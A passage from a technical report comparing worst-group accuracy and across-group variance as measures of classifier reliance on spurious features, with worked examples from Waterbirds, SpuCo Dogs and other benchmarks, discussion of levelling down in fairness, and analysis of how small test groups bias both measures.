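All three models have a worst-group accuracy of 65% and a variance of 240.25. Waterbirds on land are the worst group for all three, so naming the worst group would not tell them apart either. The main weakness of the models in the second and third rows is waterbirds in general.

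A purer case is a model that is 65% accurate on waterbirds and 99% accurate on landbirds, whatever the background, so its group accuracies are 65, 65, 99 and 99. It has the same worst-group accuracy as the worked example and a larger variance, 385, but $A$ is zero and its accuracies give no evidence that it relies on the background. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and only 1,113 waterbirds, and this imbalance alone could plausibly make a model favour landbirds.

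Average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy has the same limitation, although *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses it to measure reliance on spurious correlations. With the group sizes of the worked example (200 images in each waterbird group and 700 in each landbird group), the difference is 22.4 points (87.4 − 65) for the model that does badly on conflicting images and 26.4 points (91.4 − 65) for the model that does badly on all waterbirds, so the second model would look more reliant on the background.

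The share in the last column can also be misleading if only one conflicting group suffers. For accuracies of 95, 60, 95 and 95, all three differences are 17.5 points, so label, background and alignment each account for a third of the variance. A shortcut that hurts only waterbirds on land would produce this pattern, but so would a difficulty specific to those images. Some datasets have only one rare group, such as blond men in CelebA. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes versions of its datasets with a single minority group and a weaker correlation, and models trained on them tended to have higher group-balanced accuracy. For such data it is better to look at $A$ in points, with its sign, alongside the four accuracies. Squaring removes the sign, and a negative $A$ means that the model did better on the conflicting images.

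### Whether low variance shows low reliance on the spurious feature

The decomposition partly supports Liu and colleagues' view that low variance is a sign that a model uses meaningful features. Since $L^2$ and $B^2$ can't be negative, the difference between aligned and conflicting groups is at most $\sqrt{3v}$. On Waterbirds-100%, SupER's variance of 16.0 therefore limits that difference to 6.9 points, while ERM's variance of 778.1 allows up to 48.3. A model that relied heavily on the background, and misclassified many conflicting images as a result, would be unlikely to have a variance as low as SupER's.

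There is also direct evidence that group accuracies reflect what networks represent internally. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) compared worst-group accuracy with the distance between a network's representations of examples that share a class but differ in the spurious attribute. When the spurious correlation in the training data was stronger, ERM models had lower worst-group accuracy and larger distances. Worst-group accuracy also dropped substantially when the representations carried a lot of information about the spurious attribute, even if they also carried a lot about the label. The 2026 reproducibility study likewise found that uncorrected models did consistently poorly on minority groups, where the shortcut doesn't help.

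These results come from datasets whose groups were defined using a known spurious attribute. They are a good reason to compare models on such datasets by worst-group accuracy, but a weaker reason to treat a particular score, on its own, as evidence that a model has or has not learned a shortcut.

A classifier can have low variance without using meaningful features, most clearly when there is a second shortcut. For example, the bird photographs might carry a small, unrecorded mark left by the photographer's software that matches the correct label in 90% of the test images within each of the four Waterbirds groups. A classifier that uses only the mark and ignores the bird is 90% accurate on every group, so its variance is zero and its worst-group accuracy is 90%. If the evaluator formed groups from the label and the mark instead, the same predictions would give accuracies of 100%, 0%, 0% and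 100%. Zero variance shows only that accuracy is equal across the chosen groups, which may not account for the feature the classifier relies on.

Variance can also be low because two effects cancel. Suppose relying on the background lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points on images whose background conflicts with the label, but those images happen to be sharper, which raises accuracy by 10 points. The groups then have equal accuracy. A model that guesses at random also has low variance, even though it uses no features.

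A low worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses a shortcut, either. Ye and colleagues write that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit spurious attributes, but this holds only if the task is easy enough without them. Liu and colleagues trained and tested an ERM model on the bird region alone, so the background can't have caused its errors. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds-95% and 83.0% on Waterbirds-100%.

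Such a reference model makes the scores much easier to interpret. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) builds the idea into a "spuriousness score", which compares a classifier's accuracy on the minority groups with that of a clean classifier that doesn't use the spurious concept. A similar comparison with the worst-group figures from Waterbirds gives:

| Dataset | Background removed, ERM (%) | ERM (%) | Shortfall (points) | SupER (%) | Shortfall (points) |
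|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | 85.6 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 84.4 | 1.2 |
| Waterbirds-100% | 83.0 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.7 | 3.3 |

The small shortfalls are better evidence for SupER than its low variance is, because they allow for errors that have nothing to do with the background. The comparison is useful but still rough, because the reference is not a true upper limit. JTT, CnC, UW, Group DRO and DFR all exceed it on Waterbirds-95%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. Another possible reason is that the reference model was trained by ERM on more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Methods that give rare groups more weight also correct for that imbalance, so they could exceed the reference without overfitting.

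Variance on MetaShift has to be read differently, because the test set has no aligned or conflicting groups in the usual sense. All the test animals appear with shelves, so the variance over its two groups depends only on the difference in accuracy between cats and dogs. This difference probably reflects a spurious correlation, although the two-by-two scheme would count it as a label effect and not as a sign of a shortcut. ERM's variance rises from 10.3 and 14.2 on the two easier subsets to 411.8 and 722.1 on the two harder ones, where the dogs' training backgrounds are less like shelves. On the hardest subset, accuracy reconstructed from the published figures is about 91% for cats and 53% for dogs. Class imbalance doesn't explain this gap, since the training set has more dogs (777) than cats (611). More likely, the model learned to associate dogs with boats and surfboards and mistook dogs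 beside shelves for cats.

Group accuracies don't establish the cause, so an evaluator who needs to know it should test for it directly. One way is to change the background behind the same bird and count how many predictions change. This works even if all the groups are equally accurate. Ye and colleagues describe a similar test for models that answer questions about images, in which researchers edit the image and measure how often the answers change. Liu and colleagues use heat maps of the image regions that most affect a prediction. In their examples, the maps tend to highlight the background for ERM and the bird for SupER. These maps separately support their conclusion, though a few selected images can't show how often it holds.

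### Failures inside a group

Both measures are calculated from the average accuracy on each group, so neither shows whether a model fails on one kind of image within a group. For example, the Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land. If 60 of them were of one kind, a model could get all 60 wrong and the rest right, and its accuracy on the group would still be 90.7%.

Real data gives reason to expect such subgroups. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) trained an ERM model to recognise blond hair in CelebA and examined how it arranged the images internally. Images in the non-blond class clustered by age and by whether the person had a beard, although training had not used labels for either. The usual CelebA groups combine only hair colour and gender, so they could hide a difference in accuracy between younger and older people. The clusters show that the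 network encodes age and beards, but they don't show that its errors vary with these attributes.

Some attributes are also hard to turn into groups. Le and colleagues give the example of frequency patterns in images, which networks can use for classification but people can't see. Ye and colleagues show hospital tags, stripes and medical devices as unrecorded features that might correlate with the diagnosis in chest X-rays. They warn that a model may come to rely on other spurious correlations while a training method reduces its reliance on the one in the benchmark. A rise in worst-group accuracy would not show whether this had happened.

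This may be partly why good scores don't carry over well between benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark could perform poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.

Splitting the groups more finely exposes some hidden failures. Worst-group accuracy can only fall or stay the same after a split, for the same reason that it can't exceed worst-class accuracy, but the variance can rise or fall. Suppose four groups have accuracies of 90, 90, 90 and 50, and the evaluator divides each of the three good groups into five parts that are all 90% accurate. The variance falls from 400 to 100, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

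## When low variance comes from lower accuracy

The variance of accuracy across groups can fall because the weaker groups improved or because the stronger ones got worse. Only the first helps anyone, and the variance alone does not show which happened.

### What each measure does when one group changes

Suppose the accuracy of group $g$ changes by $\delta$ points and the other groups stay the same. The variance then changes by

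$$\Delta v=\frac{2\delta\,(a_g-\bar a)}{K-1}+\frac{\delta^2}{K}.$$

If a group above the mean improves, both terms are positive and the variance rises. If that group gets worse, the first term is negative and at first outweighs the second, so the variance falls. The variance is lowest when the group's accuracy equals the mean of the other groups, and it rises again if the group's accuracy drops further. In the worked example, the model is 99% accurate on landbirds on land and averages 80% on the other three groups. Any accuracy between 61% and 99% on that group would give a lower variance.

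Worst-group accuracy is the minimum across groups, so it never falls when a group improves. It also doesn't fall when a better group gets worse, as long as that group stays at or above the previous minimum. The table shows several changes to the worked example, with the groups in the same order as before.

| Change | Group accuracies (%) | Mean (%) | Worst group (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
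| None | 95, 65, 80, 99 | 84.75 | 65 | 240.25 |
| Best group gains 1 point | 95, 65, 80, 100 | 85 | 65 | 250 |
| Best group loses 19 points | 95, 65, 80, 80 | 80 | 65 | 150 |
| Worst group gains 15 points | 95, 80, 80, 99 | 88.5 | 80 | 99 |
| Every group drops to the level of the worst | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| A coin flip replaces half of the answers | 72.5, 57.5, 65, 74.5 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 60.1 |

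The last row describes a way to lower the variance of any two-class model. Replacing a randomly chosen share $q$ of its answers with coin flips moves each group's expected accuracy towards 50% and multiplies the variance of these expected accuracies by $(1-q)^2$. With $q=1$, every answer is a coin flip, so the expected accuracy is 50% on every group and the variance is zero apart from sampling noise.

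A classifier that always answers "landbird" is as useless as one that guesses at random, but its group accuracies are 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. Their variance is 3,333, the maximum for four groups. Variance over groups defined by label and attribute is therefore high for a constant classifier but not for a random one.

### Levelling down in published models

In law and philosophy, "levelling down" means making groups more equal by making the better-off ones worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, meaning it flags a smaller share of those who will later fall ill. The developers first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, choosing the cases where the system is least confident.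 This catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Eventually, reclassifying more Black patients would cause too many false alarms, and a gap may remain. The developers could close it by moving some white patients from high to low risk, but the system would then miss more cancers and no Black patient would benefit.

Developers can do this unintentionally. A requirement that two groups have equal recall doesn't specify how high the recall should be. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that is equal enough, and changing the least confident predictions reduces overall accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that the most accurate solution is therefore often to change such predictions in both groups, raising one group's recall and lowering the other's. They found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's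 AI Fairness 360.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods for image classifiers on CelebA, averaging results over 13 labels and treating men and women as the two groups. The existing methods narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of positive examples the classifier recognised, but lowered accuracy for both groups. Only the paper's new method, which adds synthetic training images, raised accuracy on the worse group, and even this method lowered the share of positive examples recognised.

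Zietlow and colleagues explain that large networks make almost no errors on the training images in any group, so a fairness constraint on the training data has nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images, where most of the methods never measured it. A method could still appear to reduce the gap by making the network less accurate, and they suggest that some methods may do this by adding noise to training.

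Results for the new method also show that an equality measure can get worse when accuracy improves. With men and women as the groups and 10,000 training images, the method slightly raised average accuracy, from 89.41% to 89.57%, and worst-group accuracy, from 85.68% to 85.93%, but the gap between men and women in the share of positive examples recognised grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. With four groups defined by gender and label, and 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the same gap shrank from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

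A near-random classifier has also had the smallest accuracy gap in a published table. In *TARA*, Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020) used survey answers to predict whether technology workers had sought mental health treatment. They excluded women who had sought treatment from the training data and tested on equal numbers of men and women. The variances below are calculated from the published accuracy gaps, since the variance of two groups is half the squared gap.

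| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 63.2 | 52.9 | 20.7 | 214 |
| Simpler network | 50.6 | 49.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Baseline with adversarial training | 82.2 | 79.9 | 4.6 | 10.5 |

An evaluator who ranked these models by variance would choose the simpler network, even though it performs little better than chance and has the lowest worst-group accuracy.

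Paul and colleagues recognised that neither overall accuracy nor the gap was enough, and proposed a score that combines them: $\alpha$ times the reduction in the gap plus $1-\alpha$ times the gain in overall accuracy, both relative to a baseline. With $\alpha=0.75$, the simpler network still scores 10.6, which counts as a considerable improvement. The score can be positive even when accuracy falls for both groups. When one version of their method was used to predict age from CelebA faces, accuracy on darker-skinned people fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. The published gaps imply that accuracy on lighter-skinned people fell from 81.4% to about 75.7%. The gap shrank by 1.75 points, less than its margin of error, and the score with $\alpha=0.75$ was 0.1.

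With two equally large groups, each point gained by the better group widens the gap by one point and raises overall accuracy by half a point. The score then falls by 0.25 with $\alpha=0.5$ and by 0.625 with $\alpha=0.75$. Adding accuracy to an equality measure prevents it from rewarding levelling down only if accuracy has enough weight.

### Two comparisons from the SupER tables

In Liu and colleagues' results for SpuCo Dogs, two methods have similar worst-group accuracy but very different variances. Because the four test groups are equally large, the mean accuracy of the other three is four times the published average minus the published worst-group accuracy, all divided by three. This formula also works for results averaged over training runs.

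| Method | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Mean of the other three groups (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 77.4 ± 1.6 | 85.0 | 603.9 |
| DFR | 71.3 ± 4.4 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 87.3 | 282.9 |
| SupER | 69.7 ± 4.4 | 76.0 ± 2.3 | 78.1 | 28.4 |
| UW | 84.7 ± 2.0 | 87.4 ± 0.5 | 88.3 | 6.5 |

DFR and SupER differ by 1.6 points in worst-group accuracy, well within the spread between runs. On the other three groups, SupER is about 9 points less accurate on average, which is the main reason its variance is ten times lower. A single model with DFR's mean and minimum could have a variance of at most 207, which is still seven times SupER's.

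SupER's worst-group accuracy was 15 points higher than ERM's. Applying the bounds from the previous section to the highest accuracy instead of the lowest shows that SupER's best group was at most 84%. ERM's two best groups were at about 97% or higher, so SupER was at least 13 points less accurate on the easiest images. We would expect a model that stops using the background to lose some accuracy on aligned images, because the background had been helping it there.

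The task itself doesn't require such a large loss, though, because a method can have both low variance and high accuracy on every group of SpuCo Dogs. On the published averages, UW's accuracy on its worst group (84.7%) is higher than SupER's on its best. This isn't a fair comparison of the methods, since UW had group labels for every training image and SupER had none.

On the easiest one-to-one subset of Spawrious, SupER is more accurate than ERM but has a higher variance, at 64.7 compared with 50.9. Its worst-group accuracy is 82.7%, compared with 78.4% for ERM, and its average accuracy is 90.9%, compared with 85.5%. The test set has four equally large groups, one for each breed of dog, so the other three groups must average 93.6% under SupER and 87.9% under ERM. They gained 5.8 points on average, while the worst group gained 4.3.

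An evaluator who used variance alone would prefer ERM here, even though SupER is more accurate on the worst group and, on average, on the other groups. The preference would be slight, since the standard deviations are 7.1 points for ERM and 8.0 for SupER. Other methods raised accuracy on this subset and also made it more equal across groups. CnC, for example, reached 90.0% on the worst group and 94.4% on average, with a variance of 19.2.

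### Equality or the position of the worst-off

Whether these rankings are mistakes depends on what the evaluator values. Someone who values equality for its own sake could call ERM better in one respect on Spawrious, because its group accuracies are closer together. The usual reply is the levelling-down objection, that a change is not an improvement in any respect if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite several philosophers who have debated this objection, including Derek Parfit in his essay *Equality or Priority?*. The priority view in Parfit's title is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, the worst-off should be helped first, but there is no value in taking something from the others if nobody gains by it.

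Worst-group accuracy reflects a stricter view, in which only the worst-off group counts. Paul and colleagues connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of maximizing the position of the least advantaged. This principle doesn't reward levelling down, but worst-group accuracy alone doesn't reveal it. In the first table of this section, worst-group accuracy is 65% both in the original model and after accuracy in every other group has dropped to 65%.

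Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness research usually sets out to help disadvantaged groups but measures success only by how equal the groups are, a practice they call "strict egalitarianism by default". They accept that a measure of equality gives a helpful warning that a system treats groups differently, but they object to using it to choose which model to deploy. They also criticise papers for reporting only the difference between groups, because readers then can't tell whether a smaller difference came from one group's gain or the other's loss.

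Their case is strongest where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. It is weaker where groups compete. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose 100 applicants for interview, and the model recognises strong candidates much more reliably in one group than in the other. If it became even better at recognising strong candidates in the favoured group, equally strong candidates in the other group could lose their interviews, so the difference between groups matters in its own right. Uneven service can also be a harm when everyone pays the same for it, for example through taxes. An evaluator might reasonably accept some loss of average accuracy to reduce that unevenness, though a loss that leaves the worst group no better off is harder to justify.

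Spread is also a warning about changes in the mix of groups. If the four groups start with equal shares and the shares change to $p_g$, accuracy can move by at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_g\left(p_g-\tfrac14\right)^2}\;\times\;\sqrt{3v}.$$

If one group in SpuCo Dogs grew from 25% to 40% of the images and the others shrank to 20% each, accuracy could change by up to 7.4 points for ERM, 5.0 for DFR and 1.6 for SupER. SupER is the most stable, but DFR would be 78.3% accurate even after the most harmful shift of this size, compared with SupER's 76.0% before any shift. Stable accuracy is useful for planning, but it is not enough reason on its own to prefer a less accurate model.

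An evaluator who cares about the spread but doesn't want to reward levelling down could use the mean of the squared error rates. With each group's error rate written as $100-a_g$, this is

$$\frac1K\sum_g(100-a_g)^2=(100-\bar a)^2+\frac{K-1}{K}\,v.$$

The left side shows that the measure can never rise when a group improves. Squaring also gives more weight to groups with high error rates, which fits the priority view. The right side shows that variance still raises the measure, but in a fixed combination with average error that removes the incentive to make good groups worse. The measure's square root is in percentage points. On SpuCo Dogs, it is about 22 for DFR and 24 for SupER, and on the Spawrious subset it is about 16 for ERM and 11 for SupER. Lower is better, so the ranking by variance is reversed in both cases. The measure isn't a standard benchmark measure, and squaring is only one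 way to give the worst groups extra weight.

### The same choice in a training objective

Researchers have also built each idea into training, using the losses $R_g$ on groups of training examples instead of test accuracies. Risk extrapolation, proposed by Krueger, Caballero and colleagues in 2021, adds a variance penalty to the ordinary sum of losses. Group DRO minimizes the highest loss:

$$J_{\text{extrapolation}}=\sum_g R_g+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R),\qquad J_{\text{Group DRO}}=\max_g R_g.$$

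The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the $K-1$ divisor, raising the loss of group $g$ lowers the first objective whenever $R_g$ is more than $(K-1)/(2\beta)$ below the mean loss. For example, with $\beta=10$ and four groups whose losses are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the objective is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. If the best group's loss doubles to 0.2, the objective falls to 1.7 + 0.225 = 1.925, although no group has improved. The Group DRO objective stays at 0.5, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the increase.

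The argument for the variance penalty is that it can help with shifts more extreme than any in the training data. Suppose the background matches the bird in 90% of images from one source and 80% from another, but in only 10% where the model will be used. No ordinary mix of the two sources has so few matches. In terms of matches, the new setting is eight times the second source minus seven times the first, since 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10. A small difference in loss between the two sources would become a large one in the new setting, so it can make sense to penalise differences that look harmless. Group DRO considers only ordinary mixes, with no negative weights.

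This argument is much weaker when each group is a single combination of label and attribute, as in Waterbirds. A test set can't contain a negative share of waterbirds on land, so mixes with nonnegative shares already cover every possible change in proportions. The variance penalty might still help with new kinds of images, but experiments would have to show that.

Both objectives also have little effect once a large network fits all its training examples, because the variance and the maximum of the losses are then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with stronger regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training data so closely. Zietlow and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on held-out data and collecting more examples of whichever group does worst.

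Liu and colleagues tested Group DRO but not risk extrapolation, so we can't tell from their results which objective works better. Their results show that training for the worst group can also make groups more equal in accuracy. On Waterbirds-95%, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 64.9% to 87.2% and reduced the variance from 245.9 to 28.0. The training data in Waterbirds-100% has no images from the conflicting groups, so Group DRO can't reduce the loss on them. There it reached only 56.5% on the worst group, with a variance of 495.1.

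## How very small groups distort both measures

The formulas so far treat each group's accuracy as exact, but evaluators estimate it from a limited number of test examples. The estimate differs by chance from the model's true accuracy, which is the share it would get right with unlimited examples from that group. On average, this sampling noise makes the variance too high and worst-group accuracy too low, and very small test groups cause most of the distortion.

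### Few training examples or few test examples

A group can be small in the training data, the test data or both. The model may be less accurate on a group with few training examples, and the evaluator can't tell how accurate the model is on a group if the test data contains few examples of it.

The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, but the test set has 642. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 56.5% accuracy on this group for a classifier that is 97.3% accurate on landbirds on land. Both test groups are large, so the classifier really is much worse at waterbirds on land. According to Le and colleagues, the group with the smallest share of the training data usually has the lowest test accuracy under ERM. In such cases, low worst-group accuracy and high variance correctly reflect the classifier's uneven performance.

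Because the images in Waterbirds are artificial, a group can be small in the training set without being small in the test set. Randomly splitting a natural dataset gives each part roughly the same proportions, so a group that is rare in training is also rare in testing. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,749 images of blond men, the smallest group in CelebA. Of these, 1,387 are training images, which leaves only 362 for validation and testing together.

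Some test groups in CivilComments, a dataset for recognising toxic online comments, were too small to measure accuracy well. Each group combines a label with a demographic identity. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, includes a version with a test set three times the original size. That version also merges some identities into larger groups and leaves out psychiatric or mental illness, because these groups had so little data. Leaving out a group could hide a failure, but baseline accuracy on the omitted identity seemed higher than on the others, so it probably wasn't the worst group.

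### How noisy one group's accuracy is

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent examples of the group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This is the typical size of the sampling noise. In percentage points, it comes to:

| Test examples in the group | Standard error if true accuracy is 90% | Standard error if true accuracy is 60% |
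|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| 13 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| 133 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 642 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The noise in a group's measured accuracy depends on the number of examples in the group, not on the group's share of the test set. Halving the noise takes four times as many examples. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) note in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that accuracy on a group of one is always 0% or 100%. Very small groups arise easily because the number of groups multiplies with every attribute. Three two-valued attributes, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups. A test set of 50,000 people spread evenly across them would have about 19 in each.

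The Waterbirds classifier above has standard errors of 2.0 points on waterbirds on land and 0.3 points on landbirds on land, which are far too small to explain a difference of 41 points. In CelebA, if half of the remaining 362 blond men are test images, the standard error at ERM's 41.1% accuracy is 3.7 points, so a method that scores 3 points higher on that group may not be any better.

The rows for 13 and 133 examples match the number of waterbirds on land in two validation sets, both called Waterbirds. With 13 images, one changed prediction moves the group's accuracy by 7.7 points. Choosing between training settings by worst-group accuracy on the smaller set is not much better than guessing, unless the settings differ a lot.

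The margins in most results tables don't include this noise. For example, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the hardest MetaShift subset is 52.6% ± 2.6, but that margin covers only differences between training runs, which all use the same test images. If dogs are the worse group, as the reconstruction earlier in this report suggests, testing on only 259 dogs adds a standard error of 3.1 points, which more training runs would not reduce.

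Drawing new test sets reveals the noise. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested methods for making classifiers fairer in nine experiments, each repeated on 100 different splits of the data into training and test sets. The fairness scores varied widely across splits in nearly every experiment, even though the type of classifier and the method stayed the same. Part of that variation comes from the changing training data rather than test noise, but a single split is still weak evidence that a method worked.

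### Why the measured variance is too high

Sampling noise pushes the measured accuracies apart, even when the true accuracies are equal. Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the effect. Write $a_g$ for the measured accuracy of group $g$, $\mu_g$ for its true accuracy and $\sigma_g$ for its standard error. The expected value of the measured variance is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a)]=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_g\sigma_g^2.$$

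In words, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' sampling variances, on average over possible test sets. The derivation has four steps:

1. Expand the squares in the definition of the variance, which gives $(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(a)=\sum_g a_g^2-K\bar a^2$.
2. The expected square of a noisy quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so $\mathbb{E}[a_g^2]=\mu_g^2+\sigma_g^2$.
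3. Apply the same rule to the group-balanced accuracy $\bar a$. If the errors in different groups are independent, its sampling variance is $\sum_g\sigma_g^2/K^2$, so $\mathbb{E}[K\bar a^2]=K\bar\mu^2+\frac1K\sum_g\sigma_g^2$.
4. Subtract. The terms in $\mu$ add up to $(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$, and the noise terms to $\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_g\sigma_g^2$. Dividing by $K-1$ gives the result.

The added term can't be negative, so the bias is always upward. The term is also an unweighted mean over groups, so one tiny group can dominate it.

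Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups, and the test set has 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 20 examples of them. The sampling variance is 900/2,000 = 0.45 squared points for each large group and 900/20 = 45 for the small one. The expected measured variance is therefore

$$0+\frac{0.45+0.45+0.45+45}{4}\approx 11.6.$$

The true variance is zero. Although the small group makes up only 0.3% of the test examples, it contributes 97% of the excess over that true value. Using ten times as many examples from the three large groups would lower the expected variance only to 11.3, while adding 40 examples from the small group would lower it to 4.1.

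Real datasets have groups this small. Lum and colleagues tested an income classifier on 30% of the Adult Income dataset, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. The oldest of eight age groups, people over 85, made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. If the classifier were as accurate for them as it was overall (87.3%), the standard error of their measured accuracy would be 8.6 points. This group alone would add about 9 squared points to the variance across age groups.

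Step 3 assumes that errors in different groups are independent, which is not true of every benchmark. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) computes worst-group accuracy on CivilComments over 16 overlapping groups, so a comment can count in more than one. Groups that share examples tend to have high or low accuracy together. The excess variance is then the mean sampling variance minus the mean covariance between pairs of groups, so the formula above overstates the excess if that covariance is positive.

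### Why the measured minimum is too low

Worst-group accuracy has the opposite bias, downward. As with averaging over training runs, the expected minimum can't be higher than the lowest expected group accuracy, which here is the true minimum. This holds even if the groups are not independent.

The example with three large groups and one small one shows how the same noise affects both measures. The table fixes the large groups' accuracy at exactly 90%, so only the small group's accuracy varies, and it can only be a multiple of 5%.

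| Correct out of 20 | Small group's accuracy (%) | Share of test sets | Worst group (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 12.2% | 90 | 25 |
| 19 | 95 | 27.0% | 90 | 6.25 |
| 18 | 90 | 28.5% | 90 | 0 |
| 17 | 85 | 19.0% | 85 | 6.25 |
| 16 | 80 | 9.0% | 80 | 25 |
| 15 or fewer | 75 or less | 4.3% | 75 or less | 56.25 or more |

The variance is 25 whether the small group gets 16 answers right by bad luck or 20 by good luck. Worst-group accuracy falls only in the first case. The small group's accuracy is 85% or less in about 32% of test sets, and the evaluator then reports a worst-group accuracy at least 5 points too low.

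Lucky results in the small group can't offset these errors, because the minimum stays at 90% when they occur. The expected worst-group accuracy in this table is 87.4%. Including the slight noise in the large groups lowers it to about 87.0%, compared with 89.4% without the small group.

Noise can also make the wrong group score lowest. If a model's true accuracy were 85% on one of the large groups and 90% on the small one, it would still score 80% or less on the small group in 13% of test sets. A developer who then collected more training data for the lowest-scoring group would be collecting it for the wrong group.

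The bias of the minimum is largest when several groups have similar true accuracy, because any of them can come out lowest by chance. It almost disappears when one group is far below the rest. On Waterbirds with an ERM model, the worst group's accuracy is usually so far below the others that sampling noise rarely changes which group is lowest.

### More groups from the same data

Lum and colleagues also measured these biases by simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, so group sizes ranged from 1,000 people down to 33. The groups' true accuracies were evenly spaced between a lower limit and 90%. The researchers tried several lower limits, including 90%, which makes all groups equally accurate. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 sets of results and compared the average measured value with the true one.

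They did this for six measures of how much performance differs between groups: the highest accuracy minus the lowest, the ratio of the two, the largest absolute deviation from the mean, the mean absolute deviation, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, which comes from research on economic inequality. All six were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. Worst-group accuracy was not one of the six, but the first two are calculated from it.

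The size of the effect is easy to calculate when every group's true accuracy is 90%. The table uses the simulation's group sizes and adds worst-group accuracy.

| Groups | People per group | Expected variance (true value 0) | Its square root (points) | Expected worst-group accuracy (true value 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 89% |
| 15 | 333 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 87% |
| 40 | 125 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 84% |
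| 150 | 33 | 27.3 | 5.2 | 74% |

These biases can reverse a comparison between two attributes. Lum and colleagues give the example of a text classifier evaluated across 15 age groups and 40 languages. Even if the true differences were the same for both, the classifier would appear to treat languages more unequally than ages, only because each language has fewer test examples. In the table, a model that is equally accurate on every group has an expected variance of 2.7 across ages and 7.2 across languages.

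Group sizes are a better guide to the bias than the number of groups. Lum and colleagues warn that the bias need not grow with the number of groups when group sizes are unequal. The four groups of 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 20 examples have an expected variance of 11.6, more than that of 40 groups of 125 examples each.

### Does the minimum always fall as groups are added?

Mussard and colleagues make a more general claim about worst-group accuracy. They built image datasets by redrawing photographs in different visual styles, and defined a group as one class of object in one style. Their experiments use equal numbers of classes and styles, so two of each make 4 groups and eight of each make 64. In an appendix, they argue that the expected minimum must fall as groups are added, if the group accuracies are independent draws from a single distribution. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,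 they put the expected minimum of $K$ groups at

$$m-s\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

The formula is right about the direction for a fixed model, because adding a group can never raise the minimum. But it is only an approximation for normally distributed accuracies and very large $K$. It puts the minimum of four groups 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, while the exact value for a normal distribution is 1.03. For 64 groups, the formula gives 2.88 and the exact value is 2.34.

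The assumptions also fit these datasets poorly. The accuracies don't come from one distribution, because each class has one dominant style in training, while the other groups keep only 5% to 20% of their training examples. Half of the groups are dominant when there are two classes, but only one in eight is when there are eight. The accuracies also aren't independent, because Mussard and colleagues keep all styled copies of a photograph in the same split so that a model isn't tested on photographs it was trained on. A photograph that is hard to recognise can therefore lower the accuracy of several groups at once.

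The results for one method, which trims the training groups to equal size, don't fall steadily. The table gives test worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs, with standard errors. Each model uses the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Dataset | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 52.6 ± 4.0 | 69.4 ± 2.0 | 21.5 ± 1.1 |
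| Birds | 84.2 ± 2.3 | 93.5 ± 0.5 | 84.2 ± 3.2 |
| Dogs | 46.5 ± 4.0 | 50.1 ± 3.9 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
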